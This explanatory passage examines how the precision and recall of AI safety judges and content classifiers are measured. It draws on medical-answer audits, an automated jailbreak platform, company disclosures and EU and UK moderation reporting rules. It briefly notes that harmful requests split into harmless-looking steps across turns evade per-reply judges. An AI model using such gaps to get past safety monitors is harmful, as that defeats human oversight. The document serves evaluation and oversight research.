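| Judge: unsafe | 6 | 27 |
| Judge: safe | 0 | 33 |

The judge caught all 6 unsafe answers, for a recall of 100%. Afrasyab gives a 95% interval of 61% to 100%, and an exact interval would start at 54%. If an answer counts as unsafe when any one physician says so, the judge caught 7 of 8. Six answers were again left out as impossible to judge. In the worst case, where all six were unsafe and the judge missed them, its recall was 50%.

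To show with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 90%, a judge would have to catch 29 harmful answers out of 29. If harmful answers were as common as in the third set, the physicians would have to review about 320 answers to find 29 harmful ones.

Afrasyab chose the third set by question and prompt, without looking at any judge's verdict. This avoids verification bias but changes the kind of harm the set contains. Of the eight answers that at least one physician called unsafe, seven came from the prompt that ordered the model to commit and one came from the ordinary prompt. The prompt ordering the model to commit was not part of the main comparison, and its answers may have been unusually blatant and easy to catch.

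The third set's specificity of 55% doesn't apply well to the main comparison either. A judge with that specificity would flag 45% of safe answers, but GPT-5.4-nano flagged only 37% of all answers there, so the Rogan–Gladen correction would give a negative share of unsafe answers. With a specificity of 67%, the top of the published interval, the estimate would be 6%.

Weighting can correct for enrichment when a set was sampled from real traffic and each item's chance of selection was known, but it cannot make answers to artificial prompts representative of answers to ordinary ones.

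### Choosing the sample by the judge's verdict

Checking more of what the judge flagged also finds more harmful items, but it makes weighting essential. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that runs automated attacks on chatbots, often over many turns. As the judge, GPT-5.2 sorts every reply into one of five classes, from full compliance with a harmful request to no usable response.

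A random sample would have consisted mostly of refusals. Wang and colleagues instead sampled by the judge's verdict, and members of the research team labelled the replies:

| Judge's verdict | Replies checked |
|---|---|
| Full compliance | 50 |
| Partial compliance | 50 |
| Indirect refusal | 26 |
| Direct refusal | 12 |
| No usable response | 2 |

For full compliance, the judge had a precision of 58% (29 of its 50 flags were correct) and a recall of 94% (it missed 2 cases among the other 90 replies).

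Wang and colleagues reweight some of their results because their sample doesn't represent all replies. Reweighting raises accuracy from about 84% to 98%, because refusals are common in the full set and the judge rarely mistakes them for full compliance. Cohen's kappa rises from 0.61 to 0.67. Precision stays at 58% because all the flagged replies come from a single stratum.

The 94% recall is too high because it is not reweighted. Based on the reweighted figures, correct flags made up about 2.1% of all replies and misses about 0.5%, so recall was roughly 80%. Reweighting raises accuracy but lowers recall here because it gives more weight to the unflagged replies, which include many easy refusals and all the misses.

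Even the 80% depends on two misses. Assuming half of all replies were indirect refusals, one more miss among the 26 the team checked would have lowered estimated recall to below 50%.

The team also had people check 30 replies that the judge never labelled because a content filter had blocked the request to judge them. All 30 were refusals or unusable, although the filter could easily have blocked some of the worst material. With 95% confidence, no more than about 10% of the replies blocked this way were harmful.

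People also find it hard to tell full compliance from partial compliance. When two people labelled 50 replies, their kappa for full compliance was 0.56. The measured rate of full compliance also depends on the judge. On a separate sample of 190 replies, it was 12.1% with GPT-4o and 4.7% with GPT-5.2, and in all 14 disagreements only GPT-4o found full compliance. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5.2 partly because it was stricter about what counts as full compliance, but 21 of the 50 flags they checked were still wrong. They recommend reporting two attack success rates, one that counts only full compliance and one that also counts partial compliance.

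### Raw and weighted rates in a clinical audit

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, also sampled according to a judge's verdict, but planned the weights in advance. They replayed 300 medical cases to AI systems in stages, releasing test results in the order doctors would have received them. At each stage the system had to decide on tests, treatment and whether to send the patient home. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, rated the potential harm of every decision. The researchers mainly wanted to know how often a system reached an acceptable final diagnosis after making at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm.

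The 300 cases produced 1,289 sequences of decisions. Chen and colleagues divided these into strata by three of the judge's verdicts: whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, whether any earlier decision was clinically unacceptable, and whether any was potentially harmful. They sampled 300 sequences, drawing more heavily from strata in which the judge had found a problem but taking at least two from every stratum that contained enough, including those the judge had cleared.

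Three annotators with clinical backgrounds independently scored each decision in the sample, using only the evidence available at that stage. The median score became the reference label, but a senior physician decided when the scores were far apart or someone disputed an important decision.

The weighted human labels gave much lower rates than the judge. The judge's rates below combine its published results for all the systems tested on each source:

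| Source of cases | Judge alone | Physician-calibrated | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese cardiology ward | 75% | 55.2% | 43% to 67% |
| US hospital records (MIMIC-IV) | 93% | 76.2% | 60% to 88% |
| Teaching cases (ASCENT) | 66% | 39.6% | 26% to 55% |

The paper reports a pooled judge rate of 77.0% for the cardiology ward, excluding two systems of cooperating agents. The intervals are wide, but the judge's rate is above the interval in every row.

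The gap is larger for single decisions. The judge rated 50.0% of them potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the reference labels. The rates are higher for whole sequences because a sequence counts as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe decision.

The paper correctly describes the judge's errors as mostly one-sided, but this could obscure the fact that the judge missed more than a quarter of the unsafe decisions. Its kappa with the reference labels was 0.21. Together with the two rates, this implies that the judge correctly flagged about 17% of all decisions, wrongly flagged 33%, and missed another 6.5% that were unsafe. It therefore made about five false flags for every miss, with a precision of about 34% and a recall of about 72%.

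This recall estimate is better supported than the one based on six answers. It comes from a sample that included decisions the judge had cleared, and each decision's chance of being selected was known. The annotators scored 1,372 decisions, of which probably more than 300 were unsafe.

The reference labels are the weaker part because the annotators agreed poorly about harm. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.23 on the four-point harm scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. In a pilot study, ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions and agreed barely better than chance on whether a decision was potentially unsafe. Some of the judge's apparent errors are probably cases on which clinicians disagree, so another panel might have produced a different recall.

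The judge and the annotators also used the same written guides to each disease, so they could have made the same mistakes. The three senior physicians who settled disputes were among the paper's authors and had helped define the criteria, although they didn't see the judge's labels.

Calibration also reduced the measured difference between two kinds of feedback. After a system's first error, Chen and colleagues gave it either a detailed correction or a bare instruction to reconsider, then checked the next two stages for new unsafe decisions. For the cardiology ward, the judge flagged new unsafe decisions after 45.1% of the corrections and 28.3% of the bare instructions. Physician calibration lowered these rates to 28.0% and 19.0%. The detailed correction still led to more new unsafe decisions, but the difference fell from 17 percentage points to 9. Afrasyab used no human labels but also found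 that the size of a measured difference depended on how answers were judged. The safer prompt reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 points with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge and by 13.1 with Sonnet.

### Why recall on a test set is not recall in use

Even a perfectly measured recall applies only to harmful items like those in the test. Recall doesn't depend on how common harm is overall, so it can seem safer than precision to carry over from a benchmark to real traffic. But it does depend on the mix of harmful items:

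recall = sum over types of harm of (share of harmful items of that type × recall for that type)

Suppose that 80% of the harmful conversations at the invented company are explicit and 20% are disguised as fiction or research. The classifier catches 95% of the first kind and 20% of the second, so its overall recall is 80%. The same classifier would score very differently on other sets:

| Test set | Explicit | Disguised | Recall |
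|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Obvious synthetic prompts | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Balanced benchmark | 50% | 50% | 58% |
| Adversarial prompts only | 0% | 100% | 20% |

A difficult test is useful for comparing classifiers or finding their weaknesses, but a classifier's recall may be even lower in real use than on the test. Real users may disguise their requests in ways the test's designers didn't think of.

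The company could reweight its benchmark results if it knew the mix of harmful conversations in its traffic. But that mix includes conversations the classifier missed, so the company would first need a representative sample of all harmful conversations, which it could use to estimate recall directly.

How a test set was built can also determine the result. If the company built it from conversations its classifier had missed, the classifier's recall on that set would be 0%. Almost any replacement would score higher, even one that missed just as many conversations of other kinds.

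Wang and colleagues' results show how much performance can vary with the material. They compared GPT-5.2's verdicts with those of WildGuard, an open safety classifier. The two agreed on whether the reply was fully compliant for 98.3% of 1,175 replies to direct harmful requests, but for only 62.1% of 290 replies from longer attacks. Part of the drop occurred because the second sample contained many more harmful and borderline replies. WildGuard also counts many partial answers as harmful.

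The 98.3% agreement is misleading because nearly all the direct requests were refused. The published kappa of 0.65 implies that WildGuard flagged only about half of the roughly 36 replies that GPT-5.2 labeled fully compliant.

Some harm is visible only across a whole conversation, as when an attacker asks for a dangerous procedure one harmless-looking step at a time. Wang and colleagues' judge and the people who checked it read each reply without the earlier turns, so the recall of roughly 80% leaves out misses of this kind. OpenAI made a similar point about ChatGPT in May 2026, saying that signs of risk can be subtle, spread over several messages or buried in ordinary conversation.

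### What AI companies publish

AI companies have the real traffic that outside researchers lack, but their documents often give test results rather than measurements on that traffic. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 account of sensitive conversations explains in a footnote that the company's detection system has to accept some false positives to get useful recall, but the account gives no figure for precision or recall.

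The test scores in the account measure ChatGPT's replies, not the system that detects people in distress. In an automated evaluation on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and says the error rates don't represent average traffic. OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card says the company built its new tests of emotional reliance and mental health around cases that its existing models handled poorly. Such tests, like a set of known misses, can exaggerate how much a new model improves in ordinary use.

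OpenAI's estimates for real traffic depend more directly on the detection system. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, even a detector with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 99.99% would have a precision of only about 44%. OpenAI doesn't describe correcting for the detector's errors, and if it counted flagged messages without doing so, the estimate could be much too high or much too low. It does warn that small differences in measurement can greatly change the numbers, and that its estimates may change as its methods improve.

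OpenAI also reports that the update reduced the rate of undesirable replies about self-harm and suicide in real use by about 65%. This estimate covers only the conversations that OpenAI's methods found. If the detector tends to miss conversations with subtle signs of distress, and the new model improved less in those, the true reduction would be smaller. The reference labels are also uncertain, since clinicians who rated the same replies agreed 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

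Anthropic gives more detail about its nuclear weapons classifier, including a detection rate of 94.8% on synthetic prompts. These prompts were meant to be clear examples of harmful or harmless requests, and Anthropic found real traffic more complex. Anthropic refined the classifier in response to test results and retested it. If it reused some of the prompts, the final score is probably somewhat too high.

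Anthropic reports that, in real use, the classifier caught the company's own red-teamers, who were sending deliberately concerning prompts and didn't know it was running. This is a useful test because the red-teamers could not have adapted their prompts to the classifier. But Anthropic doesn't publish how many prompts they sent or how many the classifier missed, so nobody else can calculate recall. Red-teamers' prompts may also differ from those of someone trying to avoid attention.

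A second step, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified the wrongly flagged conversations about the Middle East as harmless. The two steps together should therefore be more precise than the classifier alone, but Anthropic doesn't report the precision in use of either the classifier or the combination.

Anthropic has since published a paper on how to build safety evaluations. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* dates it to November 13, 2026, and reports that it argues single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves in real situations. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic also recommends comparing AI graders with human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests. All four academic studies above compared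 their judges with people. Afrasyab's study and the clinical audit gave intervals for their main human-checked results, but the other two gave none for their judges' precision or recall.

A classifier also catches nothing in conversations where it isn't running. Anthropic initially ran its nuclear classifier on only some of Claude's traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in coverage on platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and said it now considered it more likely that other similar gaps existed.

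If the invented company's classifier were switched off for a random tenth of conversations, its recall over all traffic would fall from 80% to 72%. A benchmark would not show this drop, and neither would an audit limited to conversations the classifier processed.

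## What can outsiders conclude when unflagged items were not randomly checked?

AI companies largely choose what to publish about their classifiers, but the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. Eight of the largest social media platforms have now published figures in a common format, and most of the figures indicate high accuracy. However, outsiders can't rerun the checks, and a platform can report recall even if it never randomly sampled the posts it left up.

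### What EU law requires

Under Article 15(1)(e) of the DSA, companies that carry or host other people's content, apart from small ones, must publish yearly moderation reports that include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error of the automated means" they use. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and, under Article 42(2)(c), break the indicators down by official EU language.

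*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a reporting template, which very large platforms first used in reports covering July to December 2025. Platforms must fill in separate rows for accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. In a text field of up to 5,000 characters, they must also describe "the accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content" and the method behind the figures.

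The template doesn't specify how to draw the sample, who should supply the reference labels or how many items they should check. It doesn't require confidence intervals either.

### Why removed content can't give recall

Taken literally, the phrase "for automatically removed content" makes recall meaningless. If the invented company blocked all 10,000 flagged conversations and reviewers checked only those, recall would be 100%, as it is in any check limited to flagged items. Accuracy would equal precision, because there would be no true negatives.

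The real recall depends on how many of the 990,000 conversations that the company didn't block were harmful. If none were, recall would be 100%, and if all were, it would be 0.8%. The blocked conversations would look the same in both cases. It is therefore sensible to read "recall" in the template as the share of all violating content that the automated system removed, and estimating that share requires checking content that stayed up.

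Another part of the template comes closer to measuring this by requiring platforms to publish a measure of exposure, such as the percentage of views that went to illegal or rule-breaking content. Wei and colleagues point out that a platform can calculate recall from prevalence and the number of removals. Outsiders can't do this with an exposure measure that counts views instead of posts, because the same share of views could come from one popular video that was missed or from many missed videos with few views each.

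### The legal case for precision and recall

When Wei and colleagues wrote their paper, a preparatory document for the template called for only an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". They argued that EU law already supported reading "accuracy" as precision and recall.

Wei and colleagues use a method of interpretation in which lawyers clarify a term in one EU law by looking at another. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy for their intended purpose. That Act drew on an expert group's guidelines, which warned in a footnote that accuracy might not be the best measure for every application and mentioned false positives, false negatives and the F1 score as alternatives. Wei and colleagues conclude that "accuracy" in the DSA should also mean whatever measure suits the application.

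They then use the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights to choose the measure. Each wrongful removal interferes with someone's freedom of expression, and each miss leaves up content that may violate someone's right to non-discrimination. Precision and recall measure these two kinds of error separately, while a single figure such as accuracy or F1 would not show whether a platform removes too much or too little. The Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business, so the law shouldn't demand more labelling than necessary. Wei and colleagues therefore tested sampling methods that need fewer labels.

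The argument from the AI Act is weaker than the argument from rights, because it bases a legal duty on a footnote in the guidelines behind a different law. But the argument from rights fits hate speech better than other harms, since a missed scam or post encouraging self-harm can hurt people without discriminating against them.

The final template names precision and recall, so platforms no longer need this argument to know which measures to report. But it doesn't specify whether the reference labels should record if content was illegal or if it broke the platform's own rules. Wei and colleagues note that checking content against the platform's rules is easier, because platforms already have working rules, whereas checking legality at scale would mean turning legal definitions into instructions that people without legal training can apply.

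### Does the law ask for the right numbers?

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, a former data scientist on the trust and safety team at the design company Canva, argues that the DSA mostly collects the wrong data. Davy distinguishes operational metrics, such as counts of removals and appeals, from evaluation metrics, which require a person to judge whether the decisions were right.

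In late 2024, Meta acted against 66.6 million posts for nudity and sexual content, roughly double the previous quarter's number. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, so some of the extra removals were probably wrong. Outsiders can't tell from these counts how many, because not everyone whose post is wrongly removed appeals.

Davy thinks the DSA requires operational metrics because its drafters started from the metrics companies already published. A questionnaire from the 2020 consultation listed metrics found in voluntary reports, and the final law requires a very similar set. Davy accepts that Article 15(1)(e) is an exception but calls the information published under it so far "essentially meaningless".

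Davy also writes that the implementing regulation "did not touch on metric definitions". This is hard to reconcile with the regulation's text, which names precision and recall, requires platforms to explain their methods, and lists further options such as specificity and the miss rate. Davy's claim is true only in the narrower sense that the regulation gives no formulas or sampling rules.

A second claim, that Meta doesn't publish estimates of its precision, is out of date. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put worldwide precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's EU reports for the second half of 2025 give 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram. Both pairs of figures may be right, since the first covers all removals worldwide over three months and the second covers automated moderation in the EU reports over six. But a reader who saw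 only one pair would think the share of Instagram's removals that were mistakes was either just under 13% or 3%.

### The first harmonised reports

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the first reports from eight platforms. All eight had problems with the format or content of their data. Only Facebook and Instagram reported accuracy measures for all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave none by language or country. The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn, which it describes as reporting for 22 languages in one place and by country in another.

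The overall scores are in the first three columns below. The last column is not in the reports:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
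| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | about 75% |
| YouTube | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% | about 59% |

If a platform measured accuracy, precision and recall on the same items, the three figures together reveal how many of those items broke the rules:

share violating = (1 − accuracy) / [1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

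The numerator is the share of items the classifier got wrong. The denominator is the number of errors, both misses and false removals, for each violating item. The results are rough because the published scores are rounded. Facebook's accuracy of 100%, for example, must be rounded up, since its classifier misses 48% of violating content.

The implied shares suggest that the platforms tested their classifiers on very different material. The shares of about 1% at Facebook and YouTube are plausible for ordinary posts, but the shares of 74% to 96% at Pinterest, TikTok and X are too high, so those three probably used test sets in which most items broke the rules. TikTok's scores also imply that its classifiers flagged roughly 60% of the harmless items in the test. If they flagged ordinary videos at that rate, TikTok would be removing most of what people post, so the harmless items in the test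 were probably ones that looked suspicious.

Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy scores can't all describe the same set of items. With a precision of 94% and a recall of 95%, accuracy would be at least about 90%, even if the test contained no correctly ignored items, but Snapchat reported 84%. The scores may be averages over several classifiers or come from separate samples. The same could be true of other platforms, and the implied shares for those platforms would then be wrong too.

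X's recall of 98.65% would be very hard to verify on real traffic. If the invented company's classifier had the same recall, its 990,000 unflagged conversations would include only about 108 that it should have flagged. Reviewers would have to read about 9,200 random unflagged conversations to expect to find one.

YouTube reported the oddest figure, a recall of 0.15% for content posted by users, compared with 99.96% for ads. At face value, of every million items, about 10,800 broke the rules and the automated system caught 16. A system that removed nothing would have had almost the same accuracy, 98.9%. Trujillo and colleagues don't offer an explanation. YouTube may have counted only a narrow group of fully automated removals as catches but included all violating content on the platform in the denominator. If so, the figure may be a more honest answer to the template's question than some of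 the near-perfect ones, but outsiders could learn little from it about how well YouTube's classifiers recognize violations.

Knowing the platforms' methods would help settle this, but Trujillo and colleagues describe only a few of the platforms' notes. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of content, or can't for some types, so it used country instead. YouTube gave narrow ranges instead of single values. The paper doesn't describe how any of the eight platforms looked for misses.

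Outsiders also can't rely on the EU's public database of individual moderation decisions to fill the gaps. For the same six months, YouTube reported 29.95 million actions on its own initiative against content for breaking its terms, but only 0.17 million appear in the database. LinkedIn reported 4.01 million, compared with 0.15 million in the database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but didn't mark a single decision in the database as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which source is more accurate.

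### How Britain plans to assess detection tools

Britain instead assesses tools for detecting terrorism and child sexual abuse material before requiring anyone to use them. Under the Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can order a platform to use accredited detection technology. A tool qualifies only if it meets minimum accuracy standards approved by the government. Ofcom published its advice on these standards in May 2026, and the government published the final version, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), in September.

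Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026) contains a draft assessment based on an audit of documents. Developers answer questions about their tool and submit evidence. Each answer earns 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if it has notable limitations, and 0 if it is missing or misleading. The assessor converts the points into scores out of 100. A tool needs at least 80 for its performance metrics and at least 40 for each other objective, such as the quality of its datasets. It also needs at least 60 overall and in each of four areas: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability.

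Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 8-9* (2026) gives five sample questions on performance metrics. If the real audit also had five, a developer would need 20 of the 25 points to score 80, which would require full marks on at least four questions. Full marks on the first question require independently verified results from large, diverse and representative tests.

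The false positive rate is the only performance measure the draft requires developers to report. This is an odd choice, because a tool that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero. Precision, recall and the false negative rate count as further evidence, but the draft sets no minimum for any of them. A tool with mediocre recall and excellent documentation could therefore score higher than a better tool with thin documentation. An assessor could still reject a very poor tool, because the draft requires the results to show that the tool can detect the material and suits its intended setting.

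Ofcom had proposed to calculate benchmark thresholds for a list of metrics if the standard included independent performance testing. It later rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Outsiders will therefore learn from accreditation that an assessor found the developer's evidence good enough, but not what share of abuse material the tool catches on a particular platform.

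### What successful appeals can prove

Outsiders may still be able to show that a published figure or target is wrong. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, propose using appeals and user reports to do this. All three work at Meta. Their paper is theoretical, and they haven't tried the method on any platform's records.

When a platform grants an appeal, it concedes that it was wrong to remove the post, so the number of successful appeals is a lower bound on the number of wrongful removals. This holds even if the people who appeal are completely unrepresentative, because wrongful removals that nobody appeals can only make the true number higher. Verification bias doesn't affect this bound because it involves no extrapolation from appealed removals to the rest.

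Some reversals aren't real admissions of error. A moderator might restore a post as a goodwill gesture, for example. If ε is the share of such reversals, then:

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε) × reversals

Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that removes a million posts and has promised that no more than 3% of removals will be wrong. That is an error budget of 30,000. The platform then reverses 47,000 removals on appeal, or 4.7%, so it has missed its target. To rescue the target, at least 17,000 of the 47,000 reversals would have to be false concessions:

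ε = 1 − 30,000 / 47,000 = 36.2%

Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even value so that readers can judge whether a platform might be wrong about more than a third of the appeals it grants. The check can also give a result before all appeals are decided. The platform would have exceeded its budget after 30,000 reversals, or 64% of the eventual total, and later appeals could only make the result worse.

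The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- Every reversal belongs to the group of removals being checked, and each removal counts only once.
- The second reviewer saw the same evidence and applied the same policy equally strictly.
- The reviewer was competent, apart from the share of false concessions that ε allows for.
- The platform set its target in advance, and the target applies to this group of removals, not to a long-run average.

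The first assumption can easily fail. If 20,000 of the 47,000 reversals concerned posts removed in an earlier month, only 27,000 would count, or 2.7%, which is within the budget. Records of restored posts may also mix successful appeals with bulk restorations after a classifier malfunctioned. Agarwal and colleagues consider this kind of mismatch the most likely reason for an apparent breach, so they recommend checking for it first. "Wrong" here means wrong under the platform's own policy, so the method can't show that the policy itself is bad.

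A bigger obstacle for outsiders is that the DSA doesn't require platforms to set targets in advance. Outsiders could still, in principle, test a published precision figure. If a platform reports a precision of 96% and has reversed more than 4% of the same removals, the figure is too high. But the template breaks complaints down by the type of restriction, such as removing a post or suspending an account, not by whether software made the decision, so outsiders can't match the reversals to the automated removals that the precision figure covers.

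The test also fails if a platform defines accuracy as the share of removals that it didn't reverse. If the invented company reversed 500 of its 10,000 flags, it could report 95% accuracy under that definition, and no number of appeals could prove the figure wrong. Rejecting more appeals would raise it further. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the DSA permits this definition and that it takes the least work to use.

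The paper proposes that platforms publish a target for each policy area, language and type of enforcement, along with the matching counts of removals and reversals. Platforms might set targets so low that they could hardly miss them. To discourage this, the paper suggests requiring platforms to publish the same targets they use internally.

There are enough reversals to make such tests worth trying. According to European Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions in the DSA's first two years, and platforms overturned about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. The 30% isn't an error rate for moderation as a whole, because contested decisions aren't a random sample, and totals for all platforms can't be used to test any one platform's target.

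### What confirmed reports can prove

User reports do for recall what appeals do for precision. If someone reports a post that the classifier left up and the platform then removes it under the same policy and on the same evidence, the classifier missed it. The number of confirmed reports is therefore a minimum for the number of misses, which puts a maximum on recall:

recall ≤ correct removals / (correct removals + confirmed misses)

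Suppose people report some of the invented company's unflagged conversations, and reviewers confirm that 600 were harmful. With 7,900 correct flags, recall can be at most 7,900 / (7,900 + 600), or about 93%. True recall is 80%, so the limit is correct but loose. If reviewers were wrong about a tenth of the 600, the limit would rise to 93.6%.

An outsider wouldn't know that 7,900 flags were correct, but could assume that all 10,000 were. The upper limit on recall would then be 10,000 / 10,600, or 94%, which is still low enough to disprove a claimed recall of 95%. As a rule of thumb, confirmed misses rule out a recall of 95% if they exceed about 5.3% of removals.

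Using an audit's best estimate of the correct removals is less safe, because it can put the maximum recall below the true recall. In a counterexample from Agarwal and colleagues, a platform makes 100 removals, all of them correct, and confirms 5 misses, but an audit estimates precision at 95%. Calculating with 95 correct removals gives a maximum recall of 95%, but the true recall could be 100 / 105, or 95.2%. The calculation needs an upper limit on the number of correct removals, such as the total number of removals or the top of the audit's confidence interval.

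If the claim is about the platform's moderation as a whole, the count of correct removals also has to include what its other systems caught. Suppose the invented company also ran a keyword filter that caught 1,300 of the classifier's 1,980 misses, and people reported 600 of the remaining 680. The two systems together would have a recall of 9,200 / 9,880, or 93.1%. Someone who left out the filter's catches would calculate a maximum recall of 92.9%, below the true value. Agarwal and colleagues regard this as the weakest point of the recall limit, because platforms run many systems side by side.

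### Why passing the check proves nothing

Suppose the invented company had promised a precision of 90%, which allows 1,000 wrongful flags. The 500 reversals would be consistent with that promise. But the company actually made 2,100 wrongful flags, so it missed its target, and most of the people affected never won an appeal. A promised recall of 90% would also be consistent with the 600 confirmed reports, although the true recall is 80%.

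A platform can pass the check because few people appeal, because it rejects most appeals or because the period for appeals has just begun. It can also pass because the second reviewers misapply the policy in the same way as the classifier and uphold its mistakes. In some cases a platform can't fail the check. If users could appeal only 2% of removals, reversals could never exceed a 3% error budget, even if every removal was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to label such results "uninformative" instead of reporting that they found no problem, and to decide in advance when they will use that label.

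Comparing successful appeals with a platform's own audit doesn't show whether the classifier has got worse. The invented company's audit estimates that 2,100 flags were wrongful, with an upper limit of about 2,400. The company could set an alarm to go off if reversals on appeal exceeded that limit. But if the classifier got worse, a sound audit would find more wrongful flags and the limit would rise too, so the alarm wouldn't go off. Agarwal and colleagues show that if the limit is too low in at most 2.5% of audits, the alarm can't go off more than 2.5% of the time, however bad the classifier is. When it does go off, the likely cause is a faulty audit or mismatched records.

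### Why two incomplete lists don't give a total

Capture–recapture can be used to try to estimate the total number of errors from minimum counts. Biologists count fish this way by catching and marking some, releasing them, and later checking what share of a second catch is marked. Similarly, if one list contains A errors, another contains B, and M are on both, the estimated total is A × B / M.

Suppose people report 600 of the invented company's 1,980 misses, and a separate keyword search finds 500. If the two lists were independent, about 152 misses would be on both, and the formula would give roughly the right total. But people and keyword searches both tend to find the most obvious cases. If 300 misses were on both lists, the formula would give 600 × 500 / 300, or 1,000 misses. Estimated recall would then be 89% instead of 80%, because a larger overlap lowers the estimated number of misses.

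Agarwal and colleagues considered using this method to combine the wrongful removals found by an audit with those found through appeals, but they concluded that the estimate would be too unstable to use. An obviously wrong removal is more likely both to draw an appeal and to be recognized as wrong by an auditor, and the chance of detection varies a lot from case to case.

Random selection would remove part of this dependence, but the overlap could still be tiny. If people had also reported one of the four misses in the invented audit, the formula would give 4 × 600 / 1, or 2,400 misses. If they had reported two, it would give 1,200. About a quarter of the time, they would have reported none of the four, and the formula would divide by zero. The company would do better to multiply the four misses by their sampling weight of 495, which doesn't require the reports.
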